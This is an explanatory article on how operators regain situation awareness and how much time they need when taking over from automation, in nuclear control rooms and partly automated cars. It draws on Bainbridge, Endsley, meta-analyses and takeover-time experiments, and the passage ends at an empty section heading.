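# Operator time and situation awareness in emergency interventions with automated systems

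## What an emergency intervention requires of a person

In an emergency intervention, a person takes over from an automated system, or corrects it, when the system has failed or reached the limits of what it can handle. Nuclear control rooms, airliner cockpits, chemical plants and partly automated cars all occasionally depend on such interventions. The person has to find out what is happening before doing anything useful, and this takes time they may not have. The problem belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems.

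Emergency interventions usually take place under supervisory control, where automation steers a process while a person watches and may step in. Under manual control, the person steers the process directly, by turning valves or moving a control column, and sees or feels each response. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), psychologists at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describe the shift to supervisory control now reaching nuclear power. Reactor operators used to build their expertise by handling analogue controls and noticing vibration or sound. In the advanced designs, they will perform few manual actions in routine operation and will mostly monitor, diagnose and manage exceptions, all through digital displays. In some designs the operator can do little more than shut the reactor down, while others rely on the operator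 to intervene in conditions that nobody anticipated.

### The steps of an intervention

In an invented example, an operator supervises a plant in which water circulates through a closed circuit and carries heat away from a reactor. An automatic controller keeps the amount of water in the circuit constant by adding more from a storage tank when some is lost. One night a pipe in the circuit cracks. The controller replaces the lost water, so the level in the circuit stays normal while the storage tank slowly empties. A few minutes later an alarm sounds because water is collecting in a drain pit under the floor.

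The operator first has to detect the signal. A person can attend to only a small part of what reaches the senses. According to an NRC literature review on how control-room crews think, detection can fail because so much meaningful information arrives that the operator misses some of it, or because the one important sign is too faint to stand out.

Next she has to orient herself. She must finish or drop the maintenance form she was filling in, silence the alarm, and look over the displays to see what state the plant is in. People who estimate response times easily forget this time. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says estimates should include some initial time for the operator to complete ongoing work, make sense of the situation and deal with what may be a large number of alarms.

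Next, the operator diagnoses the problem. Water in a drain pit could come from a cracked pipe or from a hose that the cleaners left running. The NRC review explains diagnosis with psychologist Gary Klein's data-frame theory. A frame is the story, map or mental model a person uses to connect the facts. The facts suggest a frame, and the frame determines which facts the person looks for, so neither comes first. For example, an operator who starts by suspecting the hose telephones the cleaners, while one who starts by suspecting the pipe checks the storage tank.

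Once she knows about the crack, she must decide whether to isolate the damaged stretch of pipe or shut the whole plant down. In a nuclear control room, written procedures determine much of this decision, though operators still judge for themselves what needs doing and use the procedure to confirm it. When she acts, she may make what the NRC review calls a slip, in which a skilled person does something other than what she intended, such as closing the neighbouring valve, or a lapse, in which she forgets a step or performs it at the wrong moment. She must then wait, because large valves take minutes to close and the plant needs further time to settle. She knows that the action worked only when the leak has stopped.

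Crew members share these steps, so communication and leadership take up part of the time and can themselves fail. According to the NRC review, people detect, interpret, decide and act partly in parallel, and go through the cycle repeatedly. The list is therefore better for accounting for time than for describing how people think. Even as an account of time it can mislead, because a crew that settles on the wrong diagnosis will have to spend time on that step again.

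Some interventions require almost no orientation, diagnosis or decision-making. ONR's guide gives the example of a crane driver, who is already engaged with the load, faces a small number of obvious faults, and can remedy any of them by stopping the crane. The control-room operator, whose attention is initially on a maintenance form, has to work through all three steps.

### Situation awareness

The operator must acquire what is usually called situation awareness. *'Situation awareness' in midwifery practice*, a review of research on midwives, quotes the usual definition, from a 1995 paper by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. Situation awareness consists of perceiving the elements of one's surroundings "within a volume of space and time", comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* describes this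 three-level model as the dominant framework in fields from aviation and military operations to healthcare. The midwifery review found that all its primary research papers relied on the definition, explicitly or implicitly, although theoretical writers still disagreed about whether the term means a state of mind or the process of reaching it.

In the invented plant, an operator can easily reach one of the three levels without reaching the next. Suppose she correctly reads that the level in the circuit is normal, the flow from the storage tank is high, the tank level is falling, and the drain pit is filling. She then has the first level, perception. The second level, comprehension, is understanding that these readings together mean water is leaving the circuit, and that the circuit level looks normal only because the tank is replacing what leaks away. The third, projection, is seeing that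 the tank will run dry in less than half an hour and that the circuit level will then drop fast.

An operator can have the first level of situation awareness complete and still lack the second. She takes the normal level as reassurance, makes a note to have the tank refilled, and sends a colleague to look at the pit. She could report every reading correctly and still be doing the wrong things while the tank emptied. *An Eye Tracking Based Framework for Safety Improvement of Offshore Operations* makes the general point that poor awareness in process plants makes operators slower to identify a problem, diagnose it and look for a solution.

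Some researchers doubt that situation awareness explains anything. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that some popular concepts in the field replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, and that such concepts are hard to falsify. Their example was complacency, but critics make the same charge against situation awareness. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker recalls an older warning from the psychologist John Flach that explanations of this kind are circular. An investigator says that an operator acted wrongly because she had lost situation awareness, then cites the wrong action as evidence that she had lost it.

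At least in the laboratory, awareness can be measured directly, which avoids the circularity of inferring it from the outcome. Endsley, in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, examined a technique in which experimenters pause a simulation, question the operator about the situation and score the answers. Awareness measured separately from performance is only modestly correlated with it. Bakdash and colleagues (2022) gathered 678 effects from 77 papers and found a mean correlation of 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual effects was −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a later meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the association as moderate and positive. Higher estimates deserve some suspicion. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering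 Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticised a 2019 synthesis by Endsley for using statistical significance to select and score its results, which inflates the apparent effect.

Measured awareness correlates only weakly with performance, so it is not merely another word for good performance, and the charge of circularity fails against it. The charge still holds against an accident report that infers lost awareness from the crash. The weak correlation may mean that awareness matters less than its popularity suggests, or that many of the questions experimenters ask test only the first level, on which the operator with the leaking pipe would score full marks. Either way, "she lost situation awareness" is an incomplete explanation. The term is useful for describing what an operator has and has not yet worked out at a given minute.

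### Workload, stress, startle and surprise

How quickly an operator understands the situation depends partly on the state she is in, including her workload, which is the demand that tasks place on her limited attention, memory and time. Workload tends to be uneven under supervisory control. Morrow and Hughes Green report a pattern, already visible in today's plants, of low engagement followed by sudden spikes in demand when conditions become abnormal.

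Acute stress is a short-lived physical and mental response to a threat that seems to exceed a person's ability to cope. Novelty or danger triggers this response, and the body releases hormones that help it respond (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023, *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*).

People often confuse the two remaining terms, even in the aviation literature. Startle is a reflex to a sudden intense stimulus, such as a bang or a lurch of the aircraft. Surprise is the mismatch between what happens and what a person expected. Diarra and colleagues point out that the absence of something can surprise but cannot startle, and that a person told to expect a loud noise may still flinch at it. For *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) built simulator flights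 around this difference. One had a lightning strike after a weather report that mentioned thunderstorms, which they expected to startle pilots without surprising them much. In another, the main flight display went black, which they expected to surprise pilots without startling them much. The alarm may startle the operator with the leaking pipe, but any surprise will come later, when she notices that a circuit is emptying a tank although the circuit's level is normal.

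### Time available and time required

Suppose that the storage tank holds 25 minutes' worth of water when the alarm sounds, and that the isolating valves need 3 minutes to close after the operator has given the command. The last moment at which she can still prevent harm is then minute 22, not minute 25. Time available is the time from the first indication to that last moment, here 22 minutes. Time required is the time that the person or crew needs to detect, understand, decide and complete the action. The time margin is the first minus the second, and the basic condition for any intervention is that time available must exceed time required. (The invented plant would already disappoint a nuclear regulator, since the common rule is that a reactor should need no human action for about the first 30 minutes.)

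ONR's guide sets out the same condition on a timeline. The operator's time starts when the plant indicates the need for action, not when the need arises, so a slow or badly placed sensor uses up time that isn't counted as the crew's. The guide also reserves a separate interval at the end for the plant's response, which is why the 3 minutes of valve travel are subtracted from the total. Engineers calculate the time available by modelling the fault and the plant, while analysts determine the time required by breaking the task down, running simulations or watching people do it.

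The time required is a distribution, because crews differ and the same crew differs from one night to the next. If ten crews face the leaking pipe and complete the action after 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 19, 24 and 29 minutes, their mean is 17 minutes, 5 less than the time available, but two of them are too late. Ten other crews might all take between 17 and 21 minutes, with a mean of 19. They would be slower on average, but all of them would succeed. Training that made only the fastest crews faster would improve the first group's mean without helping any more crews finish in time. Only the slow cases matter for the outcome, and in a case like this one the slow crews are quite likely to be those that telephoned the cleaners first.

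For this reason human reliability analysis, the set of methods that estimate how probable it is that people fail at a required action, puts the condition in terms of probability. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, state the quantity of interest as the probability that the time an operator requires exceeds the time available before undesired consequences occur:

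P(time required > time available)

Both the time available and the time required can vary. A wider crack, for example, would empty the tank sooner. Yet analysts have often reduced the time required to a single figure, such as the mean, the maximum or the 95th percentile. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) warns that this can hide the risk from differences among crews and plant conditions. In the example above, the mean hides that risk entirely.

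An operator who has enough time can still fail, for example by isolating the wrong pipe. ONR tells its inspectors that available time is never the sole influence on how operators perform and may not be the dominant one, because task demands, displays, procedures, training and the working environment also affect performance. ONR's guidance is also based on the premise that error is most likely immediately after an event begins, when the operator may be under stress and faces many alarms without yet being fully aware of the situation. This premise is not a measured result, but it is plausible, and if it holds, a great deal depends on how much the operator understood before the alarm went off.

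## Why people who monitor automation start an emergency with less understanding

When something goes wrong, an operator who has been controlling a process by hand knows roughly what it was doing a minute earlier, but one who has been monitoring automation often does not. Researchers describe an operator in this state as out of the loop, and they call the slower and poorer performance that follows an automation failure the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The operator with the leaking pipe was out of the loop before her alarm sounded, only partly because of her maintenance form. Even if she had been looking at the displays the whole time, she might still have understood less than someone who was topping up the circuit by hand.

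### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how people end up in this position in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest. These remaining tasks are an arbitrary collection that tends to include the hardest work, such as dealing with a fault that nobody foresaw.

The operator of an automated system has to check that the automation works, and take over or call someone more experienced when it does not. Bainbridge argued that automation undermines both jobs. Taking over requires skill and knowledge of the plant, which people keep only by using them. When the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process and ordinary actions will not fix it, so the job requires more skill than usual from someone who has had less practice. Checking is also difficult.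 The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so no person can verify its decisions as they happen. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded from this that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators of a plant with frequent alarms, by contrast, get practice in their daily work.

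Some designers still automate whatever is feasible and cost-effective and leave the rest to people by default, according to O'Hara and Higgins (2020) in *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the NRC. Plants also have a financial reason to automate, since labour makes up more than half of a typical nuclear plant's operating and maintenance costs. O'Hara and Higgins' reasons for keeping people include events that the designers did not anticipate and failures of the automation itself, which are the situations where being out of the loop does the most harm.

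*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's argument to her own profession. Human factors specialists use training, procedures and design to suppress variation in how people perform, but few of these measures would work if people did not adapt what they do to the circumstances.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument, and it contains no experiment of its own. Some of its links have held up better than others.

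### How awareness fades before the alarm

The most familiar cause is that vigilance fades. Bainbridge relied on laboratory work from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened on the display. She concluded that people cannot keep watch for rare abnormalities and that automatic alarms must do it instead, but this raises the question of who will notice when an alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

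"Humanly impossible" probably overstates the difficulty of monitoring in a control room, where operators talk, walk about and run tests instead of staring at one dial. According to Bainbridge, manual operators spot odd behaviour in the variables they use for control, but may be just as poor as people monitoring automation at spotting it in other variables.

Even alert operators check automation less when they trust it. Suppose the controller in the hypothetical plant malfunctions once in five years of the operator's shifts, and she checks it every ten minutes. At 1,700 working hours a year, she makes about 51,000 checks to catch one fault. Almost anyone would start to check less often and spend the time on something more useful.

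Researchers call this complacency, which implies a fault, although it is a fairly sensible use of time. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to the concept has force when the only evidence of complacency is the missed failure it is supposed to explain, because the explanation is then circular. Recording how often people look at the automation avoids this problem. Monitoring lapses certainly occur outside the laboratory. *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, draws on an analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992 that has a separate category for failure to monitor. However, incident reports cannot show how common such lapses are, because crews cannot report problems they never noticed.

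Bainbridge rejected the idea of keeping operators alert by making the automation fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting the system, and distrust causes its own problems. She cited a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

Bainbridge thought that even an alert and suitably sceptical operator would be at a disadvantage, because watching a process does not build the same knowledge as controlling it. A person in control remembers the results of her own earlier predictions and decisions, for example that the tank will need refilling around three o'clock or that one pump is responding slowly tonight. This knowledge takes time to build, so operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.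 An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation does not have that time, and if she must act quickly, she does so on minimal information.

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night when no manager was there. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skill. Manual control would also have kept them aware of the plant's current state. That awareness does not help when a failure develops within seconds and without warning, because only an automatic response is fast enough.

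Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect of passive watching in a 1995 experiment. Students made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. The experimenters varied how much of the decision the program made. In one condition, students decided alone. In the others, the program gave advice, acted once the student agreed, acted unless the student objected, or, under full automation, decided and acted without the student. Then the program failed, and the students had to decide for themselves.

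The students took longest to decide after full automation, which was also the condition with the lowest situation awareness. The loss of awareness was smaller when they had kept some part in the decision. They still knew the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant for the journey, so the loss was in comprehension, the second level of situation awareness, rather than perception. Their workload ratings did not differ reliably between conditions, so overload is an unlikely explanation.

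Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Participants lost understanding but kept the facts, which supports this conclusion, because people who had stopped looking should have lost both. The pattern also matches the operator who reads every display correctly and has the tank refilled. The experiment is of little use for estimating how many seconds or minutes a real operator would lose, since the task was small and the participants were new to it.

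The remaining cause is that automatic control can, as Bainbridge wrote, "camouflage" a failure until the trend is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual movements in the variables and to fail obviously. In the invented plant, the controller hides the failure by keeping the circuit level normal. Poor feedback and passivity are hard to separate here, because someone filling the circuit by hand would have found out early from having to keep opening the valve further.

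Operators also need feedback about the automation's own settings. Endsley cites an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the automation correctly flew a descent that the crew did not intend. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) uses aviation cases to argue that the interface should show crews what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed.

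### Whether more automation makes failures worse

If passivity reduces operators' understanding, people should cope worse with a failure when the automation had been doing more beforehand. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested this by pooling 18 experiments and comparing degrees of automation. In the invented plant, a program that gathers readings would have a low degree of automation. The degree would be higher if the program also inferred a leak from the readings, higher still if it chose which valve to close, and highest if it then closed the valve.

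For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by outcome. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The averages were as follows.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
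| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

With more automation, operators performed better in routine conditions and had a somewhat lower workload, but they performed worse after a failure and had less situation awareness. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

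The benefit to routine performance is well supported, but the costs are less certain. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed tests, neither the drop in performance after failure nor the drop in awareness would reach the conventional 5% threshold. Awareness fell in five experiments, showed no difference in four, and rose in two. One of the gains came from *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a thirty-person experiment that Endsley herself ran with David Kaber.

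Six experiments in the meta-analysis included the step from automation that analyses the situation to automation that chooses the action. For this step, tau for performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments measured that performance, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both. The researchers suggested that people maintain their awareness by choosing actions themselves, which fits the result of Endsley and Kiris. This idea is plausible, but a correlation from two experiments adds little evidence for it.

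### The dispute over licensed crews

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning raised a more basic objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018). Only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students, and in one of those four, military personnel worked on a task outside their expertise. The four showed no consistent pattern, and the three that measured awareness found no effect on it. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the predictions might hold for simple work that students can learn in a few hours, but saw no good evidence that they hold for complex work. Their doubts came from twenty years of realistic simulator studies.

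*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a test of the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear crews. The crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a control room and models the whole plant. A computerised system helped them test the plant's pressure relief system at four degrees of automation, starting from manual work. In some situations a valve failed to close. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance after the failure did not appear.

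Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the valve had failed while the computerised procedure system kept working. Automation that helps people manage faults might well improve how they handle a stuck valve, as long as the automation itself does not fail. In a proper test, the procedure system would have recommended a wrong step or stopped working. They also disputed the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various plant parameters were, because an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

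Some of the other points Wickens and colleagues made are weaker. The experiment had only eight crews per condition, so it could easily have missed a real difference in performance, and its null results prove little. But the small sample does not explain the significant rise in awareness. They also noted that the operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems followed the predicted trend. These ratings are useful, but people's impressions of their own awareness are a weak substitute for measuring it.

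The objection about the valve seems to refute the claim that the lumberjack effect does not apply to control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning even wrote that the model has little to offer designers of complex systems, but one experiment in which the automation kept working cannot support that. Their result still matters for emergencies, because many interventions begin as theirs did, with a fault in the plant while the automation works as intended. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argued that overly narrow definitions of automation failure limit what such models can explain, and they used three aviation safety events to show this. The leaking pipe would also be hard to fit into a narrow definition, because the controller hides the leak by working as intended.

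### What separates students from trained crews

Laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for trained crews, who should find it easier than student participants to recover from being out of the loop. A student in an experiment knows little about the task beyond what she learned that day, while a licensed operator has a detailed mental model of the plant and can infer much of its state from a few readings. The operator also has colleagues who may have noticed what she missed and procedures that specify where to look.

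Simulator studies may understate this loss of understanding. A crew that enters a simulator for an experiment expects something to go wrong within the next few hours, and boredom and years of trouble-free operation have not affected its attention. Such a study can show whether experts understand what the automation is doing when they attend to it, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would be paying attention at four in the morning.

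The NRC ran three large experiments on common control-room tasks with novices, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. In rail signalling, *Impact of Automation* (Balfe, 2015) reported that perceived workload fell as automation increased, during both normal and disrupted running, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. Less variation is valuable when the slowest people determine whether an intervention succeeds. However, the disruption was to traffic, which is a different test from a failure of the automation.

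Newer studies have not settled the matter. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared two levels of automation in a simulated nuclear emergency procedure, but they studied workload. Drivers of partly automated cars are a much larger group of people who monitor automation, but Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings about them as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, and studies disagreed about whether workload differed from manual driving.

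Evidence is scarcest for the most automated plants. *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors* (Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat, 2020) describes designs in which one operator would supervise several very small reactors, perhaps from a distant site. Researchers have begun to study how people monitor several units at once, but a 2019 trial reported in *Evaluation of a Basic Principle SMR Simulator* had only two participants, both former control-room operators. The pandemic postponed a planned follow-up with licensed operators. Microreactor designers intend to rely on physical processes that keep the reactor safe without action by a person or a computer, which would make the operator a secondary check. If the reactor behaves as they calculate, an operator who starts out of the loop will have time to catch up.

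## How long people take to regain situation awareness

Most measurements of how long people take to regain situation awareness come from studies of automated cars, usually at Level 3, or conditional automation, as defined by the engineering society SAE. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, such as on a motorway, while its driver may read or play a game. When the car approaches its limits, it issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a symbol on the dashboard. The time budget is the number of seconds the driver then has to resume driving before the car reaches the hazard or system limit.

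Published figures for how long drivers take to recover after a takeover request range from under 1 second to about 40 seconds, partly because researchers measure different stages of recovery. Suppose a driver is reading on a tablet at 120 km/h when the request sounds. She brakes after 2 seconds, which is her takeover time. After 10 seconds, her time to understanding, she knows which cars are around her and that a van on her left is gaining on her. Her steering settles after 35 seconds, which is her time to stable control.

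### How researchers measure the three times

Takeover time is the easiest to measure, because a simulator records every movement of the wheel and pedals, but researchers disagree about when it ends. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 71 papers. Takeover time ended when the driver switched off the automation in 30 of them, at the first manoeuvre in 25, and when a hand returned to the wheel or a foot to the pedal in 14. Researchers who used the first manoeuvre also disagreed about how much steering counts as one. Their thresholds ranged from 0.25 to 10 degrees, so turning the wheel by half a degree counts as a takeover in some experiments but not in others. The most common thresholds are 2 degrees of steering or 10% of the brake pedal's travel.

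A driver can pass any of these thresholds without understanding the situation. In *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, Wintersberger, Green and Riener therefore distinguish a "sufficient" handover, when the driver is physically able to steer and control speed, from a "full" one, when the driver also has complete situation awareness. They observe that few experimenters include the time it takes to reach full awareness.

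Researchers usually measure understanding with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the freeze-and-ask method that Endsley examined. Critics say it gives isolated snapshots and relies heavily on memory. For example, a driver gets no credit for a car she can't recall, even if she would have seen it when she checked her mirror before changing lanes. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, still consider SAGAT the most widely used and best validated method. They cite studies that link its scores to performance, although the average link in Bakdash and colleagues' synthesis was weak.

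Other researchers ask their questions while the simulation keeps running, or track the driver's eyes. Eye tracking works well for latent hazards, which are places where a danger could appear, such as a crossing hidden behind a parked lorry. A driver who looks there has probably projected what might happen next, and the measure doesn't rely on her memory. General eye activity is harder to interpret. *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* proposes measuring awareness in real time by counting fixations per second, where a fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one point. In Lu and colleagues' data, however, people who looked at the mirrors more often did not reconstruct the traffic significantly better, though only 21 participants had usable eye recordings.

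Researchers judge when a driver has regained stable control by measuring how far the car wanders from side to side in its lane and how many quick steering corrections the driver makes. They look for the moment when these figures level off.

### Five seconds or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) ran the best-known experiment on time budgets, reported in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*. Thirty-two BMW employees rode in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The experimenters gave them a visually demanding task on a screen and told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 15 minutes, the car in front swerved aside and revealed an accident in their lane, and the takeover request sounded. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the crashed cars, and half had 7. They could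 stop or move into the middle lane. Another 17 people drove the same route manually, without a warning sound.

Drivers acted later with the 7-second budget than with the 5-second one. With 5 seconds, they first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. With 7 seconds, the averages were 3.10 and 3.65 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists averages of 2.10 and 2.89 seconds for whichever action came first. Drivers therefore used about 0.8 of the 2 extra seconds before acting, which left about 1.2 for the manoeuvre.

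Many of the manoeuvres were poor. Most drivers in both groups did not look over their shoulder before changing lane, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot and caused a second accident. Three drivers with the 5-second budget stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Gold and colleagues also recorded the greatest acceleration in any direction, because a car becomes unstable as its tyres approach the limit of their grip.

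| Group | Drivers analysed | Mean greatest acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, 5 seconds | 15 | 6.81 m/s² |
| Manual, 5 seconds | 5 | 2.89 m/s² |
| Automated, 7 seconds | 13 | 5.67 m/s² |
| Manual, 7 seconds | 8 | 1.78 m/s² |

The most informative comparison is between drivers using automation who had 7 seconds and manual drivers who had 5. The manual drivers first acted after 1.23 seconds (excluding one who moved before the accident was visible), leaving about 3.8 seconds for the manoeuvre. The drivers using automation acted after 2.89 seconds, leaving about 4.1 seconds. They manoeuvred about twice as violently despite having slightly more time left, so a shortage of time at that point can hardly be the reason. The manual drivers had been watching the traffic for a quarter of an hour and probably already knew whether the middle lane was free.

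That comparison included only five manual drivers, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The evidence that 7 seconds is better than 5 is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was far from statistically significant, so the remaining evidence is that a few people stopped or swerved unnecessarily. Later experiments nevertheless commonly use a time budget of 7 seconds, and Lu and colleagues cite the study as finding that this is enough for a basic traffic scene. Gold and colleagues were more cautious because they still saw the effects of automation at 7 seconds.

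### How long it takes to take in the traffic

Lu and colleagues measured understanding separately from driving. They showed 34 people, aged 20 to 31, animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat, with mirrors and four or six other cars. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked each one as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed. Two groups saw the same final scenes after clips of different lengths, so the experimenters could check whether the long clips ended in easier scenes.

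Some facts took much longer to pick up than others. Participants judged the cars' side-to-side positions about as accurately after 3 seconds as after 20, presumably because a car can only be in the left, middle or right lane. Their count of the cars stopped improving significantly after about 7 seconds, and their judgement of the cars' positions along the road after about 12. Their judgement of relative speed was still improving between 12 and 20 seconds.

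Drivers take longest to judge the speed of other cars because they must first find a car, then watch its position change for long enough to see whether it is gaining on them. The eye recordings fit this account, since participants at first divided their attention about equally between the road and the mirrors, then glanced at the mirrors less often. Drivers also need relative speed more than any other information for projection, the third level of situation awareness. For example, the danger from a car 40 metres behind in the next lane depends on whether it is falling back or closing fast.

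These times could be too short for a real takeover. The participants watched from the first frame with nothing else to do, whereas a driver using a tablet has to put it down, look up and perhaps start braking while she takes in the traffic. The times could also be too long, because participants had to remember every car, including distant ones behind them that a driver could safely ignore. A driver who only needs to slow down gently in her own lane can do so long before she knows where every car is. The figures of 7, 12 and 20 seconds are therefore best read as showing the order in which people learn different things about the traffic.

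Feeling ready is a poor guide to whether a person has regained situation awareness. In a small pilot study, seven people pressed a key when they felt they could safely take over, and Lu concluded that 12 seconds was generally enough for them. In the main experiment, participants' speed judgments were still improving at 12 seconds. Participants who said they had enough time did not reconstruct the scenes significantly better than those who said they did not.

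Experiments with latent hazards test a skill closer to real driving. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, some drivers controlled a simulated car throughout, while others took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard appeared. Lu and colleagues report that drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as those who had been driving all along. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV compared shorter times in *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*. Fifty participants played a game on a tablet and then had either 4 or 6 seconds to resume driving. The 4-second group looked at 29% of the latent hazards on average, and the 6-second group at 47%. No group drove manually throughout, so it is unclear how many of the hazards an attentive driver would have missed.

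Drivers can see most of what they need to know through the windows and in the mirrors. The operator with the leaking pipe has to call up displays, compare readings and perhaps wait for a colleague to look at the drain pit, so figures in seconds should not be applied to her job. She may still learn things in the same order as drivers do, since a falling tank level, like the speed of a car, can only be seen by watching for a while.

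### How long control stays unsteady

A driver who knows where the other cars are may still steer badly. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied experienced drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. In one drive, the automation switched off for a minute after every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds or more. They reported results for 37 of the 46 participants but also wrote that 12 had missing data, which would leave 34.

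For about the first 10 seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections. The cars held their position well, but this alone does not show good control, because the drivers had probably hardly begun to steer. The number of corrections then rose sharply, the cars wandered more, and steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds.

After the switch-offs at fixed intervals, drivers looked more steadily at the road and made more steering corrections. Merat and colleagues concluded that people regain control better when they expect to have to. This may well be true, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of expectation, because the automation in the other drive switched off when a driver was looking away. The two drives therefore differed in attention as well as predictability. The difference in how much the cars wandered was also not statistically significant.

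The forty-second figure is more useful as a warning about what can happen after a successful takeover. If a second hazard appears 20 seconds after the first, a driver who took over in 2 seconds may still be correcting her steering. The figure is a poor estimate of how long a driver needs before she can avoid an obstacle, because Merat and colleagues analysed ordinary motorway driving with no need to hurry, and they compared the two kinds of switch-off with each other rather than with uninterrupted manual driving.

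### Drivers who are in no hurry

Most takeover experiments put a hazard in the road, but many real takeovers, such as those at the end of a motorway, would be routine. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton at the University of Southampton studied routine takeovers in an experiment described in EE World's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). Twenty-six people, aged 20 to 52, drove a simulator at 70 mph with and without a distracting task. Requests to take control came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds during normal motorway driving. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, and they took longer when they had been doing the distracting task.

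The slowest response took more than thirteen times as long as the fastest, likely because the drivers had no need to hurry. Long absence from driving cannot explain the difference, because the requests came less than a minute apart and everyone must soon have expected the next one. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite an earlier review in which drivers without time pressure took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure. They also note that response times have a long tail of slow drivers.

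Takeover time depends on motivation as well as ability. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) recommends further research on this distinction. A driver who takes 15 seconds may have needed all that time to understand the traffic, or she may have finished reading a paragraph first. Engineers therefore cannot use takeover times from unhurried drivers to determine how fast people could respond. Experiments with urgent takeovers give a better estimate, but drivers who skip checking their mirrors to save time have not done everything that a safe takeover requires.

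### What shortens and lengthens takeover time

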